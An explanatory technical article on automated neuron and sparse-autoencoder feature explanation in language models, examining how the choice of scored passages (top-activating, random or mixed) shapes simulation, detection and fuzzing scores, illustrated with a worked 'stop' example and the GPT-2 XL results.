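# How the choice of scored examples shapes the results of automated neuron explanation

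## How an explanation of a neuron is written and scored

Automated neuron explanation describes, in ordinary language, what the internal parts of a language model respond to. One language model reads passages on which some part of a second model is active and writes a short description of what the passages have in common, such as "legal terms and court case references". A model then predicts from the description alone where that part will be active in other passages, and the quality of its predictions becomes the description's score. The method exists because language models have far too many neurons for people to inspect one at a time. GPT-2 XL, the model on which OpenAI first tried it in 2023, is small by present standards but has 307,200 neurons of the kind OpenAI set out to explain.

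### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. A neuron is a single unit in one of those layers. It produces one number for each token, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when that number is high. A neuron that fired only on French text would be easy to describe.

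Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, and these are usually called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to count each neuron's meanings by breaking a broad first explanation into single conditions and grouping the conditions by similarity. They found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 groups per neuron in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. A different way of grouping would give different counts, but one short description will clearly miss part of what many neurons do.

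A common hypothesis about the cause is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. On that view the better thing to explain is a direction in the model's internal activity, a weighted mix of neurons, and researchers call such a direction a feature. To find features they usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features out of many thousands. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the SAE takes the vector $x$ of a layer's activations at one token and computes

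$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad x \approx b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $d_i$ is its direction, $W_e$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of $x$ and penalises feature activations, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. The run that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements among the things the features represent. Like a neuron, a feature has one activation per token, so the same procedure can explain and score both.

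Much of the difficulty in scoring explanations of SAE features comes from how rarely the features fire. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which roughly 30 to 65 are active on an average token. With 50 active, the average feature fires on about one token in 2,600. Paulo and colleagues say that most features are active on under 0.1% of their dataset, and elsewhere that activating passages make up under 0.01% of the relevant passages. Features fire more often in some other SAEs. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports median frequencies of 0.24%, 0.43% and 1.10% of tokens for three designs.

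### Explain, simulate, correlate

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work copies or modifies. An explainer model writes an explanation of a neuron in a subject model, and a simulator model makes predictions from that explanation. In the original work, GPT-2 XL was the subject and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator.

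The first step is to run a large body of text through the subject model and record the neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the text as 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each from the model's training data. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a university course page, gives the number of excerpts as 50,000. The next step is to find the excerpts that contain the neuron's highest activations on a single token.

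The explainer then receives the top five excerpts, each laid out as a list of tokens with each token's activation beside it, and writes a phrase or sentence describing when the neuron fires. Lee and colleagues note that this layout takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself and is hard for people to read. When they replaced it with plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens, the average prompt shrank from 2,338 tokens to 959. The new layout improved explanation scores when GPT-3.5 was the explainer but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

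In the third step, the simulator receives the explanation and some new passages without their activations, and predicts an activation value for each token. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) extended the method from neurons to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They used whole numbers from 0 to 10 for the predictions and rescaled the true activations to match.

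The last step compares the two sets of numbers. Write $a_t$ for the true activation on token $t$, $s_t$ for the simulated one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ for their averages over all the tokens scored. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values. A score of 0 means that there is no linear relation between them, which is what guessing would give, and a negative score means that the predictions tend to be high where the true activations are low. The score ignores the overall scale of the predictions. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 4, 0, the score is 1 although the predicted peak is half the right height. If the simulator predicts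 0, 4, 4, 0, wrongly giving the second token the same activation as the third, the score drops to 0.58. If the true activation is 0 on every token, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

The explanations for the first five features, in arbitrary order, of one SAE that Cunningham and colleagues trained included "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" (0.55), parts of personal names (0.33), legal terms (0.19) and "actions performed by a subject or object" (−0.11). OpenAI treats a score of at least 0.8 as meaning that an explanation accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored this high.

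Correlation is a stand-in for a more demanding test called ablation scoring. In ablation scoring, the experimenter replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. This change is compared with the change caused by holding the neuron at its average value. A score of 1 means the simulated values caused no change, and 0 means they did no better than the average value. Atkinson and Feucht call ablation scoring the gold standard, but it takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation after finding it a reasonable proxy.

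### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token is difficult for a model when most of the numbers are zero. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, proposed two simpler tests in which the scorer answers yes or no. Paulo and colleagues developed them further. In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation.

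Paulo and colleagues illustrate both detection and fuzzing in their prompts with the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". In the detection examples, the right answer is yes for a fragment about the "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" and no for one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The matching fuzzing example marks "tight end" in the Gronkowski fragment, and the right answer is again yes. Another fuzzing example marks "about" and "men" in a remark on offensive line coaches, and the right answer is no even though the subject is football.

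EleutherAI's detection test used five activating passages from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution and twenty random passages on which the feature was inactive. Its fuzzing test used seven activating passages from each tenth, with the correct tokens marked in five and random inactive tokens marked in the other two. Each test gives an accuracy, usually balanced so that the larger group of items does not dominate. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) instead reports an AUC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 on either measure, so a detection score of 0.5 does not mean the same thing as a simulation score of 0.5.

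The same explanation can also score well on one test and poorly on another. Paulo and colleagues examined a feature whose explanation was "verbs that link a subject to additional information", plus a remark about formal tone. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could match a marked "is" to the description, but 0.43 on detection, because the description was too vague to pick out which sentences the feature fires on. Another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to work out which parts of the address were active. Across 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. This makes sense if simulating a sparse feature mostly means finding the few tokens with nonzero activations, which is close to what fuzzing checks.

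The case for the newer tests is largely their price. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each feature on 100 passages:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | 100,000 features, Llama 70B | 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

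Prices have changed since, but the ratios matter more. The cheaper form of simulation costs at least five times as much as the other two methods, and the more expensive form costs about thirty times as much. The cheaper form requires the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which the providers of the leading closed models did not make available. Simulation scores tend to use very little text, in large part because of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, scored each feature on ten fragments totaling 640 tokens.

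### Too broad and too narrow

During the original project, Leo Gao of the OpenAI team came across a "don't stop" neuron and noticed that explanations were often too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that the neuron was active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" got a high score. In EleutherAI's version of the example, a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", so the explanation "the word stop" is too broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

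Telling these faults apart requires more than one metric. Coverage, which many papers call recall or sensitivity, is the share of activating examples that fit the explanation. Specificity is the share of non-activating examples that do not fit it. Precision is the share of examples fitting the explanation that activate the feature.

Invented figures make the difference visible. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 passages. In 60 of them "stop" follows "don't", in 40 it follows "won't", in 900 it turns up in some other way, and the remaining 99,000 do not contain it. A scorer that applies each explanation to the letter would get these results:

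| Explanation | Coverage | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The word stop" | 100% | 99.1% | 10% |
| "Stop after don't" | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The broad explanation is wrong nine times out of ten when it predicts activity, but its specificity still looks excellent because the 99,000 passages without the word are easy to reject. On a test of the 100 activating passages and 100 random non-activating ones, the broad explanation gets about 199 of the 200 right and the narrow one gets 160. If we replace the random passages with 100 in which "stop" follows some other word, the broad explanation gets only 100 right, while the narrow one still gets 160 and now ranks higher.

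Simulation has the same weakness. EleutherAI describes it as biased toward recall, since a simulator could predict activity on every "stop" and still get a high correlation. If nearly every "stop" in the scored passages follows "don't" or "won't", the passages contain almost no evidence that this prediction is wrong.

### Two places where examples are chosen

The procedure uses two sets of examples, and a phrase like "top-activating examples" in a methods section can refer to either. The explainer describes the first set. Bills and colleagues gave it the five passages that activated the neuron most strongly, while Paulo and colleagues gave it forty passages of 32 tokens. The explanation is then scored on other passages, because one that merely listed the words in the first set would predict the activations there very well. According to *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024),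 the original work scored each explanation on five to ten new excerpts. Cunningham and colleagues used five additional strongly activating fragments and five random ones on which the activation varied. In most of their comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating passages, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 non-activating ones.

Changing the explainer's input produces a different explanation, which may be better or worse. The scoring passages don't affect the explanation, but changing them can still change the score a lot, as in the "stop" example. A simulation score of 0.6 or a detection score of 0.8 therefore means little unless one knows which passages were in the test, and anyone producing such a score has to choose those passages beforehand.

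## What top-activating, random and mixed samples each measure

The "stop" feature is simple enough that we can calculate exactly what each kind of sample would measure. Suppose the invented corpus now has 1,000,000 passages. The feature fires on 1,000 of them, of which 600 contain "don't stop" and 400 contain "won't stop". The word "stop" occurs in 10,000 passages, so 9,000 contain it without activating the feature. As before, the broad explanation is "the word stop", the narrow one is "stop after don't", and the scorer applies each literally. Suppose also that the feature fires slightly more strongly after "don't" than after "won't", so the top-ranked passages all contain "don't stop".

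### Top-activating passages

If the scorer judges whole passages, a test on the top passages alone measures the share of them that fit the explanation, which is coverage of only the strongest activations. Both explanations get 100%, as would "English text", because the test includes none of the 400 activating passages that the narrow explanation misses or the 9,000 others on which the broad one wrongly predicts activity.

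Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, prove the general point. They had in mind a practice that is common in research on image models, where human raters look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and say whether a description fits them. Let $a$ be a list with a 1 for every highly activating input and a 0 for every other input, and let $c$ be a list with a 1 for every input that fits the description. The share of highly activating inputs that fit is

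$$\frac{a \cdot c}{\lVert a \rVert_1} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the highly activating inputs that fit and $FN$ counts those that don't. The right-hand side is the definition of recall. Wherever $a$ is 0, the entry in $c$ drops out of the product, so nothing the raters might say about the remaining inputs can change the score. That is also why the practice is cheap, since nobody has to label the remaining inputs.

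Token-level correlation is a harder test, because even a top passage consists mostly of inactive tokens. In a 64-token passage with one active token, a simulator that identifies that token but gives one other token the same high value gets a correlation of 0.70 instead of 1. On top passages, a simulation score therefore measures how well the explanation locates the active token in text known to contain one. The explanation "English text" would fail this test, because it gives the simulator no reason to prefer any token.

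The two "stop" explanations still score 1. Each top passage has a "stop" after "don't", and few have a second "stop", so both explanations lead the simulator to the same token. The 63 inactive tokens count as counterexamples, but most are words that neither explanation could apply to.

### Random passages

A random sample estimates how well the explanation fits the whole corpus, which is what most readers would take a score to mean. But if a neuron activates on only one passage in 1,000, a sample of 100 random passages has a $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, chance of containing no activations. Every true activation is then zero, so the correlation is undefined.

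Another 9% of such samples contain exactly one activating passage. If that passage contains "don't stop", the narrow explanation gets a correlation of 1. If it contains "won't stop", the narrow explanation predicts no activity in any passage, so its predictions don't vary and the correlation is undefined. A researcher would need 10,000 random passages to get about ten activating ones.

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty with images. Most concepts are so rare that a small uniform sample may not contain a single example. The paper estimates that labeling every image instead, with three raters per image, would cost around $600 for one neuron and one explanation.

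Gao and colleagues considered precision extremely expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, so they turned to a much simpler kind of explanation. Their method, an improved version of Neuron to Graph, describes a feature as a set of short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can cheaply match against a large amount of text. One of the explanations they show had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. However, token patterns can only capture very simple features.

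### Mixed samples and the activation rate

Most researchers compromise by scoring some activating passages together with some random ones. Paulo and colleagues say that combining top-activating and random passages biases the score but reduces its variance without requiring hundreds of examples. A mixed sample estimates how well the explanation would fit an artificial population in which the researcher sets how often the feature fires. In the "stop" example, the feature might fire half the time instead of one time in a thousand.

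The effect of that decision is easiest to calculate if the activity and the prediction are both yes or no. This simplification probably loses little information for SAE features. Paulo and colleagues argue that a predictor that outputs either zero or the feature's average nonzero activation could capture most of a sparse feature's variance.

Let $\pi$ be the share of passages in the sample that activate the feature, $r$ the explanation's coverage, and $f$ its false-positive rate, which is one minus its specificity. The explanation fits a share $p = \pi r + (1-\pi)f$ of the passages. The covariance between activity and prediction is $\pi r - \pi p$, which simplifies to $\pi(1-\pi)(r-f)$. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

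$$\varphi = (r - f)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p(1-p)}}$$

The broad explanation has $r = 1$ and $f = 9{,}000/999{,}000$, or about 0.009. The narrow one has $r = 0.6$ and $f = 0$. If the activating passages come from the whole range and the others are random, changing the mix changes neither $r$ nor $f$. It changes only $\pi$, and yet the scores move a long way:

| Share of passages that activate the feature | Precision of "the word stop" | Correlation, "the word stop" | Correlation, "stop after don't" |
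|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.1% | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 92.5% | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 52.9% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 0.1% (the true rate) | 10.0% | 0.31 | 0.77 |

The ranking reverses when about 1.3% of the passages are activating. The broad explanation has a specificity of 99.1% in every row, so its false alarms grow with the number of inactive passages, from about one per 100 hits in an even mix to 9,000 per 1,000 hits over the whole corpus. For an explanation with complete coverage, $\varphi^2$ is precision times specificity, so the correlation falls with precision. The narrow explanation has no false alarms, so additional inactive passages don't lower its correlation.

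The gap is wider for rarer features. If the feature fired on only 100 of the 10,000 "stop" passages, the broad explanation would score 0.10 over the corpus but 0.99 in an even mix. This fits Gao and colleagues' warning that overly broad explanations become a more serious problem as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific.

All of these figures assume that the activating passages come from the whole activation range. If the researcher takes them from the top instead, they all contain "don't stop", and the narrow explanation covers nearly all of them. It then scores about 1.00 and the broad one 0.99, so a top-and-random sample can hide both faults at once. With only 25 random passages, there is also an 80% chance that none of them contains "stop" without activating the neuron, in which case the test provides no evidence against the broad explanation.

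The definition of "random" also matters. Cunningham and colleagues require the activation to vary within each random fragment. For the "stop" feature, this rule would exclude all 9,000 counterexamples, leaving only activating passages.

One advantage of an even mix is that it tolerates mistakes by the scorer. Suppose the explanation is perfect but the scorer misjudges 1% of passages of either kind. The correlation is 0.98 in an even mix but only 0.30 at the true rate, because the 9,990 false alarms far outnumber the 990 hits. The broad explanation does slightly better than 0.30 when the scorer is flawless. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* warns of the same effect with human raters, who got about 13% of labels wrong even for neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard". A low score at the true rate can therefore result from scorer mistakes rather than a bad explanation.

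Balanced accuracy, the usual measure for detection and fuzzing, equals $(r + 1 - f)/2$, which by contrast does not depend on $\pi$. Whatever the mix, the broad explanation ranks higher, with 0.995 against 0.80 for the narrow one. Changing the proportions therefore can't reveal that the broad explanation is too broad, but replacing the random passages with near-miss negatives can. With correlation, a researcher who knows how the sample was built can also reweight it to estimate the score at the true rate.

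### Which metrics notice a bad explanation

Oikarinen and colleagues tested which metrics are reliable regardless of how rarely a neuron fires. They started with an explanation they knew to be correct, represented by labels marking which inputs contain the concept, and corrupted the labels in two ways. In the missing labels test, they removed about half of the positive labels at random to simulate an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they roughly doubled the number of positive labels by adding them to random inputs, to simulate an explanation that is too broad. A useful metric should give a lower score in both cases.

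They rescaled the metrics to run from 0 to 1. A metric passed if it fell by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. They used real neurons from vision and language models, and simulated neurons whose activity perfectly matched concepts found in 0.01% to 49.9% of inputs.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: Pearson correlation with uniform sampling, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (IoU) and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. IoU is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one. Oikarinen and colleagues still have doubts about cosine similarity, because adding the same constant to all of a neuron's activations makes it nearly useless.

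The "stop" corpus shows why the others fail. These are the scores over all 1,000,000 passages, with the outcome of the two tests beside them:

| Metric | "The word stop" | "Stop after don't" | Outcome of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (coverage) | 1.00 | 0.60 | Fails on extra labels |
| Precision | 0.10 | 1.00 | Fails on missing labels |
| Accuracy | 0.991 | 0.9996 | Fails on both |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.995 | 0.80 | Fails on extra labels |
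| F1 | 0.18 | 0.75 | Passes |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.60 | Passes |
| Correlation | 0.31 | 0.77 | Passes |

Accuracy is almost perfect for both explanations because 990,000 passages don't contain "stop". AUC also fails to detect extra positive labels, and with yes-or-no predictions it equals balanced accuracy. For a perfectly explained neuron that fires at rate $\gamma$, doubling the number of positive labels lowers balanced accuracy by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$. At a rate of 0.1%, the drop is 0.0005, which is too small to notice in practice.

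Correlation passes with uniform sampling, where doubling the labels for a rare neuron lowers the score from 1 to about 0.71. It failed on extra labels when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. With this sampling, extra labels lowered the score in every trial for simulated neurons active on half of the inputs, but in only 92.8% of trials for those active on 10%, 22.6% for those active on 1% and 2.7% for those active on 0.1%.

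Those last three figures are close to 93%, 22% and 2.5%, the chances that 25 random inputs include at least one added label. So the small number of random inputs is part of the problem. A larger random sample would include added labels more often, but in an even mix the correlation would still fall by only about 0.001 at a rate of 0.1%.

Real explanations may not go wrong at random. Someone who describes a neuron for one breed of dog too broadly will probably say "dog" rather than add unrelated pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues checked this on an image classifier by replacing the random additions with the next larger category in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The top-and-random correlation then fell for 70% of neurons, compared with 47% for random additions, and balanced accuracy fell for 65%, compared with none. They call the results essentially identical. The same metrics do pass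 both tests, but the random version seems to exaggerate how insensitive some of the failing metrics are.

A metric can pass both tests and still be poor, so they also tried the metrics on neurons with known concepts. They scored every combination of neuron and explanation and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, with 1 as a perfect result. Uniform correlation averaged 0.88, the best of any metric, compared with 0.67 for recall and 0.66 for top-and-random correlation. Most of these neurons were in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron's function is known in advance. Neurons in the middle of a network may behave differently.

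*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the explanations that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL. It checked whether neurons activate on "all and only" the strings that fit their explanations, and found high error rates even among the explanations with the most confident scores. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to top-and-random sampling, which is plausible because scores from their own version of it changed little when extra labels were added.

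### The case for scoring the strongest activations

Top activations are still worth looking at. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI reported top-and-random scores partly because so many neurons are polysemantic. Such a neuron may have no simple explanation that covers all of its behavior, but it is still useful to know whether the method would work if each unit had only one meaning.

SAE features are supposed to have a single meaning, but EleutherAI found that a feature's weak activations tend to be less related to what it seems to represent, especially in smaller SAEs, and are harder to score. If the weak activations are mostly noise, an explanation shouldn't score lower for ignoring them.

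Oikarinen and colleagues disagree. They argue that an explanation that captures only one of a neuron's several meanings is too specific, and that its score should reflect this. They also cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which neurons that looked interpretable from their top examples in one dataset seemed to do something completely different in another. Oikarinen and colleagues think this was partly caused by looking only at the top examples.

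The disagreement is partly about two separate choices, which the "stop" example can distinguish. Suppose the feature has an activation of 10 on its 1,000 original passages and 1 on another 9,000 passages of cooking instructions that don't contain "stop". The explanation "stop after don't or won't" describes the strong activations exactly but omits the cooking instructions. If any nonzero activation counts as a yes, its coverage is 10% and its correlation over the corpus is 0.31. If the correlation uses the actual activation values, it is 0.96, because the strong activations account for most of the variance. The explanation "the word stop" has a correlation of only 0.30 with those values.

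So a researcher can care mainly about strong activations and still penalise an explanation that is too broad. Ignoring the cooking instructions is a reasonable choice about which part of the feature to explain, but leaving out the 9,000 passages where "stop" occurs and the feature does not activate is much harder to defend, because the explanation makes a wrong prediction about each of them.

How much the top activations leave out will vary from neuron to neuron. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people rate explanations of 100 neurons in each of two image models and estimated how well the explanations correlated with the neurons' full range of activations. The best of the five explanation methods averaged only about 0.2, and it was the only one optimised for the whole range and not just the highest activations. Newer methods that use large language models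 did no better than simpler ones, which the researchers attributed partly to overly specific descriptions that came from focusing on the top inputs.

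## Mixed and random scores for GPT-2's neurons

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues published explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons and reported two kinds of simulation score. They calculated one on random passages alone and the other on a mix of top-activating and random passages. The two scores gave different impressions of how well the method worked, and later researchers have argued mostly about the mixed score.

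### Why there were two scores

*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) restates OpenAI's reasons. A small random sample can miss a neuron's activations altogether, and overly broad explanations tend to score well on a top-and-random sample.

Atkinson and Feucht report that the random-only scores were generally low and fell with depth, while the top-and-random scores were more encouraging. OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. It also found that the method worked worse on larger models, and suggested that later layers may be harder to explain.

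Cunningham and colleagues found the same gap when they scored SAE features both ways. They describe the random-only score as a measure of how well an interpretation of the top activations explains the entire range. The SAE features still beat the alternatives on random passages, most clearly in the early layers, so the choice of passages changed the scores more than it changed how the methods compared.

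A low score is hard to interpret without a baseline. OpenAI used a table of each neuron's average activation on every token in the vocabulary, predicting the neuron's activity on new text by looking up each token and ignoring the words around it. The team also gave GPT-4 the tokens with the highest averages and scored the explanation it wrote from them.

The invented "stop" feature fires on a tenth of the passages containing "stop", so such a table would give every "stop" the same small value and everything else zero. Because correlation ignores scale, the table would score 0.31 over the whole corpus, the same as the explanation "the word stop". An explanation that mentions "don't" ought to score higher, and if it doesn't, describing the context has not improved the prediction. The table does have the advantage of holding a separate number for each of about 50,000 tokens, while an explanation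 is one short phrase. Bills and colleagues note that Dan Mossing of the OpenAI team also used the comparison to find many of the less trivial neurons, including neurons for similes.

### Layer 10 and the explanations that scored 0.8

Even with top-activating passages in the sample, neurons in layer 10 averaged only 0.147. One possible reason is that single neurons are the wrong thing to explain, so OpenAI also searched for directions in the layer's activity that would be easier to explain. Atkinson and Feucht describe a procedure that starts from a random direction and alternates between two steps:

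1. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates its activations from the explanation.
2. With the simulated activations held fixed, an optimiser adjusts the direction so that its real activations correlate better with them.

The resulting directions averaged 0.718 on top-and-random samples, better than about 98.5% of the neurons. So the method can produce high scores when the unit suits it. But this procedure optimises the score directly, and it changes the direction to fit the explanation as well as changing the explanation to fit the direction. If a direction fires on "stop" only after "don't" and GPT-4 explains it as "the word stop", the error barely lowers the score on a top-and-random sample, so the optimisation does almost nothing to correct it.

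The best single neurons did about as well. OpenAI counted over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the 2023 test by Huang and colleagues, puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI took such a score as a sign that the explanation covers most of what the neuron does at its strongest activations. A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions, after rescaling, account for 64% of the variance in the neuron's activations on the scored passages.

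That is a narrower claim than saying what the neuron does. OpenAI added that most of these neurons were not very interesting. It also warned that a high-scoring explanation could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to score it, because the explanation only describes a correlation.

### Testing "all and only"

Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all strings that fit the description and on no others. They tested 300 neurons chosen at random from those scoring at least 0.8.

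Each neuron had two sets of test sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. If the neuron stayed inactive on one of these phrases, the explanation had wrongly predicted activity. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for token sequences that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each sequence fit the explanation. If a sequence didn't fit, the explanation had missed it. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. They removed the mistakes and ambiguous cases, and used a program instead of GPT-3.5 for explanations about spelling.

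Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, for a mean F1 of 0.56. The errors look like this:

| Explanation | Neuron active, as predicted | Predicted, but neuron inactive | Neuron active, but not predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | In a sentence about Philadelphia |
| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | In a sentence about revamping a website |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | In a sentence about a doorknob |

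The explanations were informative, since F1 was 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons. But within the high-scoring group, explanations with higher simulation scores didn't tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a strong relationship is harder to detect in such a narrow range. Still, the result gives no reason to trust an explanation that scored 0.95 more than one that scored 0.80.

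The test counts any activation above zero as firing, however weak, whereas OpenAI had only made a claim about strong activations. This can hurt recall, but it helps precision, because even a faint response to "Thursday" would count as a success. Huang and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on each neuron's activation, which in effect let the data choose the cut-off. The F1 rose only to 0.60, so the choice of zero explains little of the shortfall.

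Vague wording is probably part of the reason for the mixed scores. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella, so two readers could give the same neuron different F1 scores.

### How 0.8 and 0.56 can both be right

The simulation scores came from ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues use the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". In their own test, half of the sentences written from the explanation should contain "2001", so its precision is 0.50. On OpenAI's ten passages, the mistake has no effect unless "2001" happens to appear. If a fraction $n$ of the corpus's passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random ones does is

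$$1-(1-n)^5 \approx 5n$$

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance is about 0.5%. The top passages could contain it too, but otherwise the explanation can get a perfect score.

Low recall can go unnoticed in a similar way. Suppose this neuron also activates weakly on "pizza", which is as common in the corpus as "2000". The explanation then covers only half of the activating passages, and its F1 is 0.50. But the top five passages all contain "2000", and the five random ones probably contain neither word, so the simulation score can still be 1.

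Both numbers are accurate, but they measure different things. The score of 0.8 measures how well the explanation predicts activity on a neuron's strongest passages and a little ordinary text, a sample that leaves out most possible counterexamples. The F1 of 0.56 measures how well the explanation works as a rule for when the neuron fires. Someone who wants to know roughly what excites a neuron can use the 0.8 score, but someone who plans to use the neuron as a detector needs the F1.

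Selecting the top scores probably widens the gap. A score based on ten passages depends partly on luck, so the top 0.6% of 307,200 scores will include many explanations that scored well because of the passages used. The same explanations would probably average lower on a new set of ten passages, even with the same method.

### Whether the model uses the neuron

Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test of whether the model relies on the neurons as their explanations suggest. For example, the model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The experimenter records a neuron's activation on "The year after 2000 is" and substitutes it for that neuron's activation during the 2023 run. If the model relies on the neuron for the year, its answer should change to 2001.

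They tested four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), which cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, using tasks such as unit conversion and naming capitals. They ranked neurons by how well each concept explained them according to GPT-4, replaced the activations of increasing shares of the top neurons (1%, 6% and so on), and counted how often the output changed as expected. Neurons chosen this way did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for those chosen for numbers, which did better.

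Some neurons could change the output, and choosing them by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. But these groups still contained hundreds of neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron was enough.

This result makes the explanations less useful for editing a model, but it doesn't contradict the simulation scores. A neuron can respond reliably to years even if the model can predict the next year without that neuron. OpenAI had listed this as a limitation, giving the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences, and an explanation based on the input text would be the same in either case.

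### Splitting a score into two parts

Huang and colleagues looked for errors outside the ten passages. One can also ask what the explanation got right inside them. A simulator can earn a high correlation by finding the active tokens within each passage, or by predicting more activity in the top-activating passages than in the random ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, separates the two with a formula that splits a simulation score $r$ exactly:

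$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} \;+\; r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta$$

Let $a_{kt}$ be the true activation on token $t$ of passage $k$, $\bar a_k$ the average over that passage, $\bar a$ the average over all the tokens scored, and $n_k$ the number of tokens in the passage. A hat marks the same quantity for the simulated activations. Then:

- $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in the true activations that lies between passages, $\eta^2 = \sum_k n_k(\bar a_k-\bar a)^2 \big/ \sum_{k,t}(a_{kt}-\bar a)^2$. It is 0 if every passage has the same average and 1 if the activation never varies within a passage.
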